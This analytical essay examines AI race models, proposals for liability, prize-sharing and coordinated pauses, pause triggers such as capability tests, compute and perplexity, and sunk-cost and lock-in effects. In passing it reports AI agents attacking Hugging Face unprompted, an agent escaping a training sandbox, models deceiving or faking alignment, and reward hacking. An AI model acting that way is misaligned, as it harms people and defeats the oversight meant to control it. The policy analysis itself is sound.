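A larger catastrophe does restrain a developer who thinks the rival might hold back. With a loss of 30,000, even a 2 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to restrain the developer. Tan cites a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes players before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, each player assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AI companies and governments believe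 about one another.

The cancellation also weakens if going first adds risk. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but its comparison of leading and following assumes the launch happens at the same time either way. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy later and the extra time would reduce the chance of danger from 20 percent to 15 percent. Then, even if the rival is certain to deploy, going first is better only if the loss is below 1,600.

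If the developers differ in how careful they are, the size of the loss matters again, but a larger loss can make the race worse. A developer who thinks its rival's version has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous gains an extra tenth of the loss by going first, which is 30 if the loss is 300 and 300 if it is 3,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. If two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, both hurry, even though at most one of them can be right.

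### Liability, shared prizes and warning shots

Tan's first remedy is liability that falls only on the player who deploys, so that it does not cancel out. The leader would put up money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty must be imposed before any catastrophe, because nobody might be left to collect it afterward. Tan calculates that the liability must be 2D (600 if D is 300) to make the leader as cautious as the planner.

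Under that formula, the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. Under the mechanism Tan describes, the leader would forfeit the deposit for any uncertified launch, so a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or 120, would be enough. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and expects the scheme to work best for disasters that people survive. A smaller deposit would still help, because any liability raises the value at which the players start to race.

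The second remedy is to share the prize. In the case above, the follower would have to receive 47 percent of it for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. With an equal split, nobody would have a reason to go first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, under which the winner promises in advance to share the profits. It would be hard to enforce, since Tan also assumes that the winner of the race will dominate everyone else.

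Monitoring is a partial remedy. A developer that can see its rival is years from deploying has time to wait. But one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this concern with evidence from people playing a simplified race. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier actions.

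Tan predicts that warning shots, meaning disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race unless they lead to liability or prize-sharing. A warning shot may persuade players that the harm from a catastrophe, D, is larger, but D cancels out of the calculation. A warning shot may even speed players up if each thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

A warning shot can also change π, however, and π does not cancel. Suppose an accident persuades both players that the chance of a safe AGI is 0.4 instead of 0.8. In the case above, the value at which they start to race then doubles from 10 to 20, because the prize is less likely to materialize. The race therefore starts later, but the planner's threshold rises much more, from 160 to 920.

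Tan's draft dates from May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That warning shot contributed to the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI before any new liability existed. But the known delays lasted only weeks or months, and neither company stopped competing, so Tan's prediction may still be right about longer ones.

### Whether danger can restrain rivals

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Tan's in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop their technology, and can pause and resume freely. Safety research advances at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

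The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value to the firms as it actually has. Suppose profits would grow 5 percentage points a year faster if both firms raced than if both paced, and that a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, firms that start level cannot keep to the safe pace if the effective hazard is below 0.05 a year. If it is above 0.10, they can keep to that pace, and they cannot both race permanently. Between those values, either lasting pacing or permanent racing is possible.

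Each limit is the hazard above which slowing down is worth the lost growth. If the two firms could decide together, they would lose 5 percentage points of growth by slowing down, so they would do it once the hazard exceeded 0.05. A firm whose rival races regardless would lose 10 points by slowing down alone, so it keeps racing until the hazard exceeds 0.10.

These firms hold back in response to danger because the leader's choice changes the risk. In Tan's race, a player that holds back only lets its rival launch instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses lowers the risk at once, and the rival can see this and respond. A warning shot that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard could therefore move them from racing to pacing. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth.

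In this example, the firms would still race at a hazard just under 0.05 a year, which means almost a 40 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cares only about its own profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted some of society's losses.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

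In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting computing power in such an industry could therefore make AGI less safe, though it would still delay it. The model also suggests that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower itself.

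*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that a lab's hazard does to others, and the contest for the prize. Liability addresses the harm to others, and prize-sharing addresses the contest. Neither would restrain a lab that was too impatient to value a safer future.

### Pausing if others pause

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* as an example of firms that want to stop only if their rivals do.

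Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to organize such a pause in 2023. Under their proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to those already released and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the result and do the same. The first developer then finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

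In the invented project, such an agreement helps the developer by lowering h, the chance that the rival deploys during the wait. If h is 50 percent, waiting is worth −6.25, so the developer goes ahead immediately, which is worth 20. If an agreement reduced h to 10 percent, waiting would be worth 36.75, and the agreement would be worth 16.75 to the developer even though it requires a pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a single auditor the right to test all their models and tell the other developers when a model fails, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the auditor best balanced usefulness with what was achievable in 2023, but they wanted a legal duty eventually. An auditor might also avoid some antitrust problems, because competitors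 would not need to negotiate with each other.

A developer can break a contract and pay the penalty. To discourage this, Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and having cloud companies cut off computing power during a pause. A developer could also abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up with its rivals or, if it is ahead, to hold them back. The proposal relies on transparent tests and whistleblowers to prevent this, but leaves open which test results should count as a failure.

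*Racing to Ruin* shows why each firm needs to see quickly that the other has stopped. In this model stopping is permanent, and a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen if neither trusts the other to be rational. Better monitoring does not always help, because it also gives each firm a reason to let the other stop first and follow only after confirming that it has.

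Secrecy about unreleased models makes pacing harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can race undetected until it deploys, and by then it has a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could detect racing sooner and so make pacing possible in more cases.

Anthropic set out its conditions for a pause in June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" would have to stop under the same conditions. Each would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is needed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests that Anthropic may be too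 pessimistic about the effect of setting an example, but only if rivals believe the commitment.

In practice, these conditions require China's agreement. Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the proposal as a collective pause that could work only if both the US and China took part. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea in their September talks on AI.

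The terms of a pause would be hard to agree on even if verification worked. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader holds back while the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China. But a month before setting out its conditions for a pause, Anthropic said it was essential that the US and its allies stay ahead. A pause that froze the American lead would meet that demand, but China would have to accept staying behind.

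## What evidence should start a pause

The value of a plan to pause later depends on how reliable its trigger is, meaning the observation or date that should start the pause. The invented project was worth 76 with a conditional pause only because a warning always came before the harm and never came for a safe project. A real trigger can miss a danger or give a false alarm.

Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and a paused project yields −20 whether or not it was dangerous. Among 100 such projects, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. The test passes 72 of the safe ones, which gain 100 each, and flags the other 8. It catches 16 of the dangerous ones and misses 4, which lose 300 each. Pausing on every alarm is therefore worth

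0.72 × 100 − 0.08 × 20 − 0.16 × 20 − 0.04 × 300 = 55.2

This is well above the 20 from going ahead with no pause, but 20.8 below the value with perfect warning. Misses account for 11.2 of the shortfall and false alarms for 9.6. If the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous projects, it misses 12 of them instead of 4, and the value falls to

0.72 × 100 − 0.08 × 20 − 0.08 × 20 − 0.12 × 300 = 32.8

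The plan is worth 20 + 56c − 96f, where c is the share of dangerous projects that the test catches and f is the share of safe ones that it flags. Pausing when the test flags a project is better than having no trigger only if the test is at least 1.7 times as likely to flag a dangerous project as a safe one.

False alarms matter less when the developer can resume. If a false alarm only delayed a safe project by one period, at a loss of 5 percent, the plan with the better test would be worth 64.4. A larger possible loss makes misses matter more. If a dangerous project loses 3,000, the same plan is worth −52.8, and the developer should not start unless the test catches at least about 89 percent of dangerous projects.

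A good trigger is observable, comes before the harm and is hard to game. A warning that comes after the harm counts as a miss, and so does a sign in company records that nobody reads. Gaming is harder to notice because the test looks the same as before. If a developer learns to evade the test on half of the projects it would have caught, the catch rate c drops from 80 to 40 percent and the plan's value falls by 22.4.

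### Capability tests

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six abilities that could serve as triggers. One is advising a non-expert well enough for them to make a basic chemical or biological weapon, and another is raising moderately resourced states' programs for such weapons to the level of top experts. Two more concern hacking, and one concerns persuasion. The last is the ability to do the work of a top AI company's research teams or otherwise speed up AI progress dramatically.

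In listing possible triggers, Karnofsky looked for AI abilities that might arrive soon and that, without strong safeguards, would have a nontrivial chance of causing over $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to adopt, since a developer can adopt an easy one without waiting for a trigger. Karnofsky calls the list a starting point, and discloses a marriage to Anthropic's president and, through it, a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

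In 2024 companies mostly ran much easier tests, such as whether a model could answer questions about biological weapons. A model that fails such a test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but the developer would have no harder test to show this, so it should assume the model may well be dangerous. Developers who followed this rule would raise more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous models.

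*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that fewer and fewer tests can show that a model is below a danger threshold. AI companies justify releasing models partly by citing results from such tests. Testing models on unsolved problems is one possible replacement, but a model's failure to solve an open problem in mathematics would be little evidence that it can't help someone make a weapon.

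Capability tests can also miss dangers that nobody listed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hacking skill, which is on Karnofsky's list, but they attacked without being told to, and a skill test does not measure that tendency.

Developers usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Karnofsky found these thresholds vague. One of OpenAI's, for instance, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training, which left OpenAI a lot of room to interpret its own results. Anthropic later ran into the same ambiguity with its own thresholds.

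### Computing power

A trigger based on computing power is easier to define. The usual figure is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer does to train a model. So far lawmakers have used such figures to decide which developers have legal duties, but the same figures could trigger a pause. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that larger training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that the size of a run roughly predicts the model's abilities. A compute trigger could therefore take effect before training starts, but only while scale is the main source of new abilities.

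Evidence that this no longer holds came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that the 10^26 threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers.

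backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's very strongest models may still have used more than 10^26.

Deciding whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold takes only arithmetic, but it requires the developer's compute figures. Labs usually keep these secret from competitors, and outsiders overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator would therefore need a right to see the records.

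### Incidents, assessed risk and dates

An incident can start a pause even if nobody predicted that kind of danger. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and that OpenAI responded in September by temporarily halting work on its strongest models. An escape is a useful trigger if it comes before serious harm, but some dangers may cause a catastrophe without any near miss first. Also, the company itself usually decides whether an incident is serious enough to justify a pause.

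In theory, the best trigger is the assessed level of risk, because it can take all the evidence into account. In the example, continuing is worth 100 − 400p, where p is the chance of danger, and stopping is worth −20, so the developer should stop once p exceeds 30 percent. An alarm from the better test raises p from 20 to 67 percent, and a clean result lowers it to about 5 percent. If the possible loss is 3,000, the threshold falls to 3.9 percent, so the developer should stop even after a clean result.

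But nobody can measure p directly, so the AI Futures Project's cap on monthly risk would depend on the judgment of outside assessors. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely is also a trigger that depends on judgment, in this case the company's own. In the same essay, Amodei proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, which would give outsiders evidence to dispute a company's judgment.

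A calendar trigger requires almost no judgment. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, starts when it finishes training a frontier model, though a company could shorten such a wait by claiming that training finished earlier than it did. The trigger isn't evidence of danger, so the wait is useful only for what people learn or fix during it. It delays both safe and dangerous models, and unless the rule provides for an extension, it ends on schedule even if researchers have just found something alarming.

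### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that all labs could use. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probability P to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln P. Its loss on a text is the average over all tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to that average.

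A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a fair coin toss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

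Pachocki wants labs to commit to not crossing a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the programs that monitor models' written reasoning. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

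Perplexity has two advantages over the triggers above. It doesn't require guessing in advance which abilities will be dangerous, and unlike a compute threshold, it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Nobody knows which score corresponds to danger, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

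### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

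| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If a model's danger depends on its capability, a loss limit would give few false alarms but miss many dangerous models.

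Kaplan also objects that labs could game the limit. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. If a limit covered only pretraining, labs would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, contributed to some recent incidents.

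Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that a lab could easily spoil its own score on purpose, but thinks most other measures are even easier to game. The post also describes a problem with comparing loss per token across labs. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but labs would still have to use the same text, and at present each uses its own.

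Even an honest limit on perplexity would not amount to a pause. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

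Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the labs would verify the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers similar measures, including how well people oversee AI agents and how a lab divides its compute. None of these can trigger a pause until labs agree on the value at which they must stop.

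Using several measures catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the developer in the example has two independent tests, each as good as the better one above, and pauses if either gives an alarm. Together the tests catch 96 percent of dangerous projects but flag 19 percent of safe ones. The plan is worth 55.5, hardly more than the 55.2 with one test. But if a false alarm delays the project by only one period, the second test raises the value from 64.4 to 73. Extra measures therefore help most when a lab can find out that an alarm was false and resume. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

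### Signs that have already appeared

The argument for retroactive if-then commitments is that AI companies should now act as if they had promised in 2020 to pause if their models deceived people, behaved in a misaligned way or pretended to share their developers' aims. AI models have since done all of these things, or nearly so. On this view, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and those safeguards are in place. People can dispute whether a particular model met a particular condition, but the argument treats a system that looks potentially dangerous as reason enough to pause.

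The argument is a useful check on companies because people get used to signs that once alarmed them, and those with a stake in continuing development may do so faster. A condition that someone would have written in 2020 isn't affected by this.

But some of the signs may have been poor indicators of danger. If a sign appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects and 60 percent of safe ones, pausing on it is worth only 7.2 in the example, less than having no trigger. In 2020 nobody could know how often harmless advanced systems would show these signs, because such systems did not exist yet. A strict rule to pause at any misaligned behavior would have halted AI development in 2016 over OpenAI's boat-racing program. The program's fault foreshadowed the Hugging Face attack, but nobody could have told from it how soon the attack would come.

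A warning sign can still justify a pause even if no catastrophe has followed it. After an alarm from the better test, the chance that the project is dangerous is 67 percent. If a dangerous project has a one-in-two chance of causing harm each year, a year without harm lowers the chance that it is dangerous to 50 percent, and a second year lowers it to 33 percent. This is still above the 30 percent at which the developer should stop.

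A company may have good reason to move a threshold as people learn more, but it may also move it to avoid a pause. A revision is more credible if the company announces it before any model reaches the old threshold, and if the reason concerns how well the warning sign predicts the harm, such as evidence that harmless models often show the sign. The fact that rivals have not stopped may be a good reason not to pause, but it does not make the model safer.

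The direction of the changes also matters. A developer's current estimate of the danger should equal the average of the estimates it expects to hold later, weighted by their probability. In the example, 24 percent of projects get an alarm, which puts the chance of danger at 67 percent, and 76 percent get a clean result, which puts it at 5 percent. The weighted average is the original 20 percent. A developer that is learning should therefore sometimes become more worried. If every revision loosens the rule, the developer either was too cautious at the start or is making excuses. Better safeguards can also justify loosening the rule, but the developer can say in advance which safeguards would be enough.

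By these standards, Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold seems to reflect learning. The change would make the rule stricter, and Anthropic first proposed it in June, before the Hugging Face attack. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But the proposal places no burden on Anthropic until a legislature adopts it.

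## How sunk costs and lock-in weaken the willingness to pause

With the better of the two tests, a conditional pause was worth 55.2 in the invented project. That figure assumes that the developer stops whenever the test raises an alarm. A developer that ignores every alarm gets only the 20 from going ahead. Let p now stand for the chance that the developer acts on an alarm. The plan is then worth

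20 + 35.2p

If waiting has a 50 percent chance of bringing news, it is worth 47.5, and planning to pause later is better only if p is above about 78 percent. If the chance is only 10 percent, waiting is worth 24.7, and a p of 14 percent is enough. The table compares several versions of the plan with waiting when waiting is worth 47.5.

| Version of the conditional pause | Value if the developer always stops | p needed to beat waiting |
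|---|---|---|
| Perfect warning, stopping loses 20 | 76 | 49% |
| Better test, a false alarm delays the project by one period | 64.4 | 62% |
| Better test, stopping loses 20 | 55.2 | 78% |
| Better test, stopping loses 40 | 50.4 | 90% |
| Better test, stopping loses 60 | 45.6 | Waiting is always better |

After an alarm, the chance of danger is 67 percent and continuing loses 167 on average, so stopping remains the right choice even at much higher costs. A developer that would lose 60 by stopping should have waited at the start, but if it has gone ahead and an alarm comes, it should still stop.

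A company may calculate differently because it gets most of the gain and bears only part of the harm, so it may continue even when it fully understands an alarm. If stopping would lose the company 20, continuing is better for it as long as it would bear less than 80 of the loss of 300. If stopping would lose it 100, that threshold rises to 200.

### Why stopping takes worse news than not starting

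Money already spent should not affect a decision, since nobody can get it back, but people often argue otherwise. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes Senator Jeremiah Denton, who said in 1981 that ending a canal project after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Congress instead needed to know whether the finished canal would be worth more than the remaining cost of building it.

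Past spending can, however, make continuing cheaper than starting afresh. If a data center costs $10 billion and its owner has already spent $9 billion, finishing it makes sense as long as it will be worth more than $1 billion, even if the owner regrets having started. Someone starting from nothing would need it to be worth more than $10 billion.

The invented project has the same asymmetry. A developer that expects no news should start only if the chance of danger is below 25 percent. Once it has started, stopping loses 20, so it should stop only if the chance is above 30 percent. If stopping loses 60, that threshold rises to 40 percent. With a loss of 60 and a 35 percent chance of danger, the developer should therefore continue the project, even though it should not start one at that level of danger.

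Economists call this hysteresis. The standard model is in Dixit (1989), *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*. In one numerical example, a firm pays 4 to enter a market and then spends 1 a year to make one unit of its product. It can leave for free but must pay the 4 again to return. The interest rate is 2.5 percent.

If the price never changed, the firm should enter at any price above 1.10, which covers the running cost of 1 and the interest on the entry cost of 4, and leave at any price below 1. But if the price moves randomly, with a volatility of 10 percent a year, the firm should not enter until the price reaches about 1.47 or leave until it falls to about 0.77. At 0.80 the firm loses 0.20 a year but stays, because the price may recover and coming back would cost 4. Dixit (1992) notes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms do operate at a loss for long periods.

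For an AI lab, the equivalent of the 4 in Dixit's example is whatever it would take to resume after a pause. But Dixit's firm can wait for the price to recover because a bad year costs it only about 0.20, whereas a lab that continues after an alarm, hoping that later tests will be more reassuring, risks catastrophe in the meantime. Hysteresis is therefore better at explaining why companies would hesitate to pause than at justifying their hesitation.

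Pure research may be easier to abandon. *Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds, 1999) models a research project that may or may not produce a discovery, and finds that a firm may abandon it quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while still expecting a profit. A lab might drop a line of research just as quickly, but data centers are closer to Dixit's case.

### Escalation of commitment

Some people also continue when they have no good reason to. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and the classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made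 the first.

Students who had themselves chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing project when they feel responsible for it.

Arkes and Blumer tested whether money already spent makes people more willing to continue a project. They told students that a company could spend $1 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, although a competitor was already selling a better one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. When it had not begun, only 10 of 60 chose to start. In a repeat of the experiment, students with a nearly finished project also rated its chance of financial success higher, at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among those who would be starting.

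A developer that has invested heavily may therefore underestimate the danger as well as be reluctant to stop. A bias of seven percentage points would not matter after a clear alarm, but it could in a close case.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. A theater sold season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, and those with discounts used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. If the effect of a payment fades within months, old spending on AI should matter little, but AI companies make new investments every quarter, which could renew the effect.

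Staw's result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people, who gave more money to successful projects regardless of who had made the first decision. Their version left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice, and that step might have made the students feel more committed. But Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had already rerun Staw's most important condition and seen no escalation. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

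The broader sunk-cost effect has held up better. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 measurements and found clear evidence for the effect, but did not find that training in economics reliably reduces it. In an experiment in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was better in every respect, but 23 percent kept the ticket they had earned. About a third of this came from people's tendency to overvalue what they own.

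These experiments are a reason to doubt that AI executives will always stop when they should, but we cannot use them to estimate p, because most participants decided alone, about small or imaginary sums, and none answered to a board or a regulator.

Self-interest may also lead an executive to continue a project after investing in it. In experiments reported in a Harvard dissertation (Umphres, 2020), 2,754 US adults rated decision makers who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. A chief executive may therefore expect to lose standing by pausing, even when pausing is right. This is a reason to give the decision to someone whose reputation does not depend on the project, such as a regulator.

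### How a technology becomes hard to leave

Lock-in can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Brian Arthur showed this in 1989 with a model of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A, and half value B at 10 more than A. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for the next person.

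Once technology A is more than 10 adopters ahead of technology B, even people who like B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. The outcome depends on who happened to choose first. If B would have improved more with wide use, everyone could end up with the worse technology even though each person chose sensibly.

In 1985, Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept people from switching to a faster layout designed by August Dvorak.

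Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the example in 1990. They found that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime US Navy test in which Dvorak himself seemed to have been involved, and that a more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage. They also argued that harmful lock-in should be rare, because anyone who sees a better path can profit by helping people move to it.

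Their second argument is weaker when applied to AI safety. A company that made a better keyboard could have sold it, but the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe would go to everyone, including people who paid nothing for it. Their first argument is a useful warning against assuming that the path people are on must be a bad one.

Increasing returns also affect some kinds of pause much more than others. Businesses rebuild their software around AI models, and their staff forget how to work without them. This makes it costly to withdraw a model already in use, but adds much less to the cost of delaying the next one, because a hospital that relies on today's model can keep using it.

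David Collingridge described a problem that regulators face, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the invented project, the test improves while p falls. A conditional pause that uses the weaker test, which catches 40 percent of dangerous projects, is worth 20 + 12.8p. If the developer would act on 90 percent of these early alarms, and we ignore any harm in the meantime, the better test is worth waiting for only if the developer would still act on at least a third of its alarms later. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since people cannot expect to predict a technology's effects. An AI developer could follow this advice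 by signing data center leases that allow it to suspend work cheaply.

An industry can also create lock-in on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed, so that when they challenged the license, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

Once a plant is half built, its owners, workers and suppliers each stand to lose a lot if work stops, so they have reason to organize to keep it going. An accident would harm more people, but each of them faces only a small risk and so has less reason to get involved. Organized opponents can also weaken a law before the conditions that trigger it are met, as they have done with several AI laws.

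### What debt changes

A company that has borrowed must also consider its lenders. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models an AI company that owes its lenders a fixed payment each year. Its shareholders can default, in which case the lenders take over. The company can change its product in two ways. A "patch" is cheap and easy to reverse, while a "pivot", such as moving to a new base model, is expensive and harder to reverse.

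When default is near, a pivot is a bad deal for shareholders, since they pay for it and the lenders may get much of the benefit. They may therefore refuse to make a change that would raise the total value of the company. Buhai proves a limit on how much value is lost this way:

A − (S + Y) ≤ E[e^(−rT) × φ]

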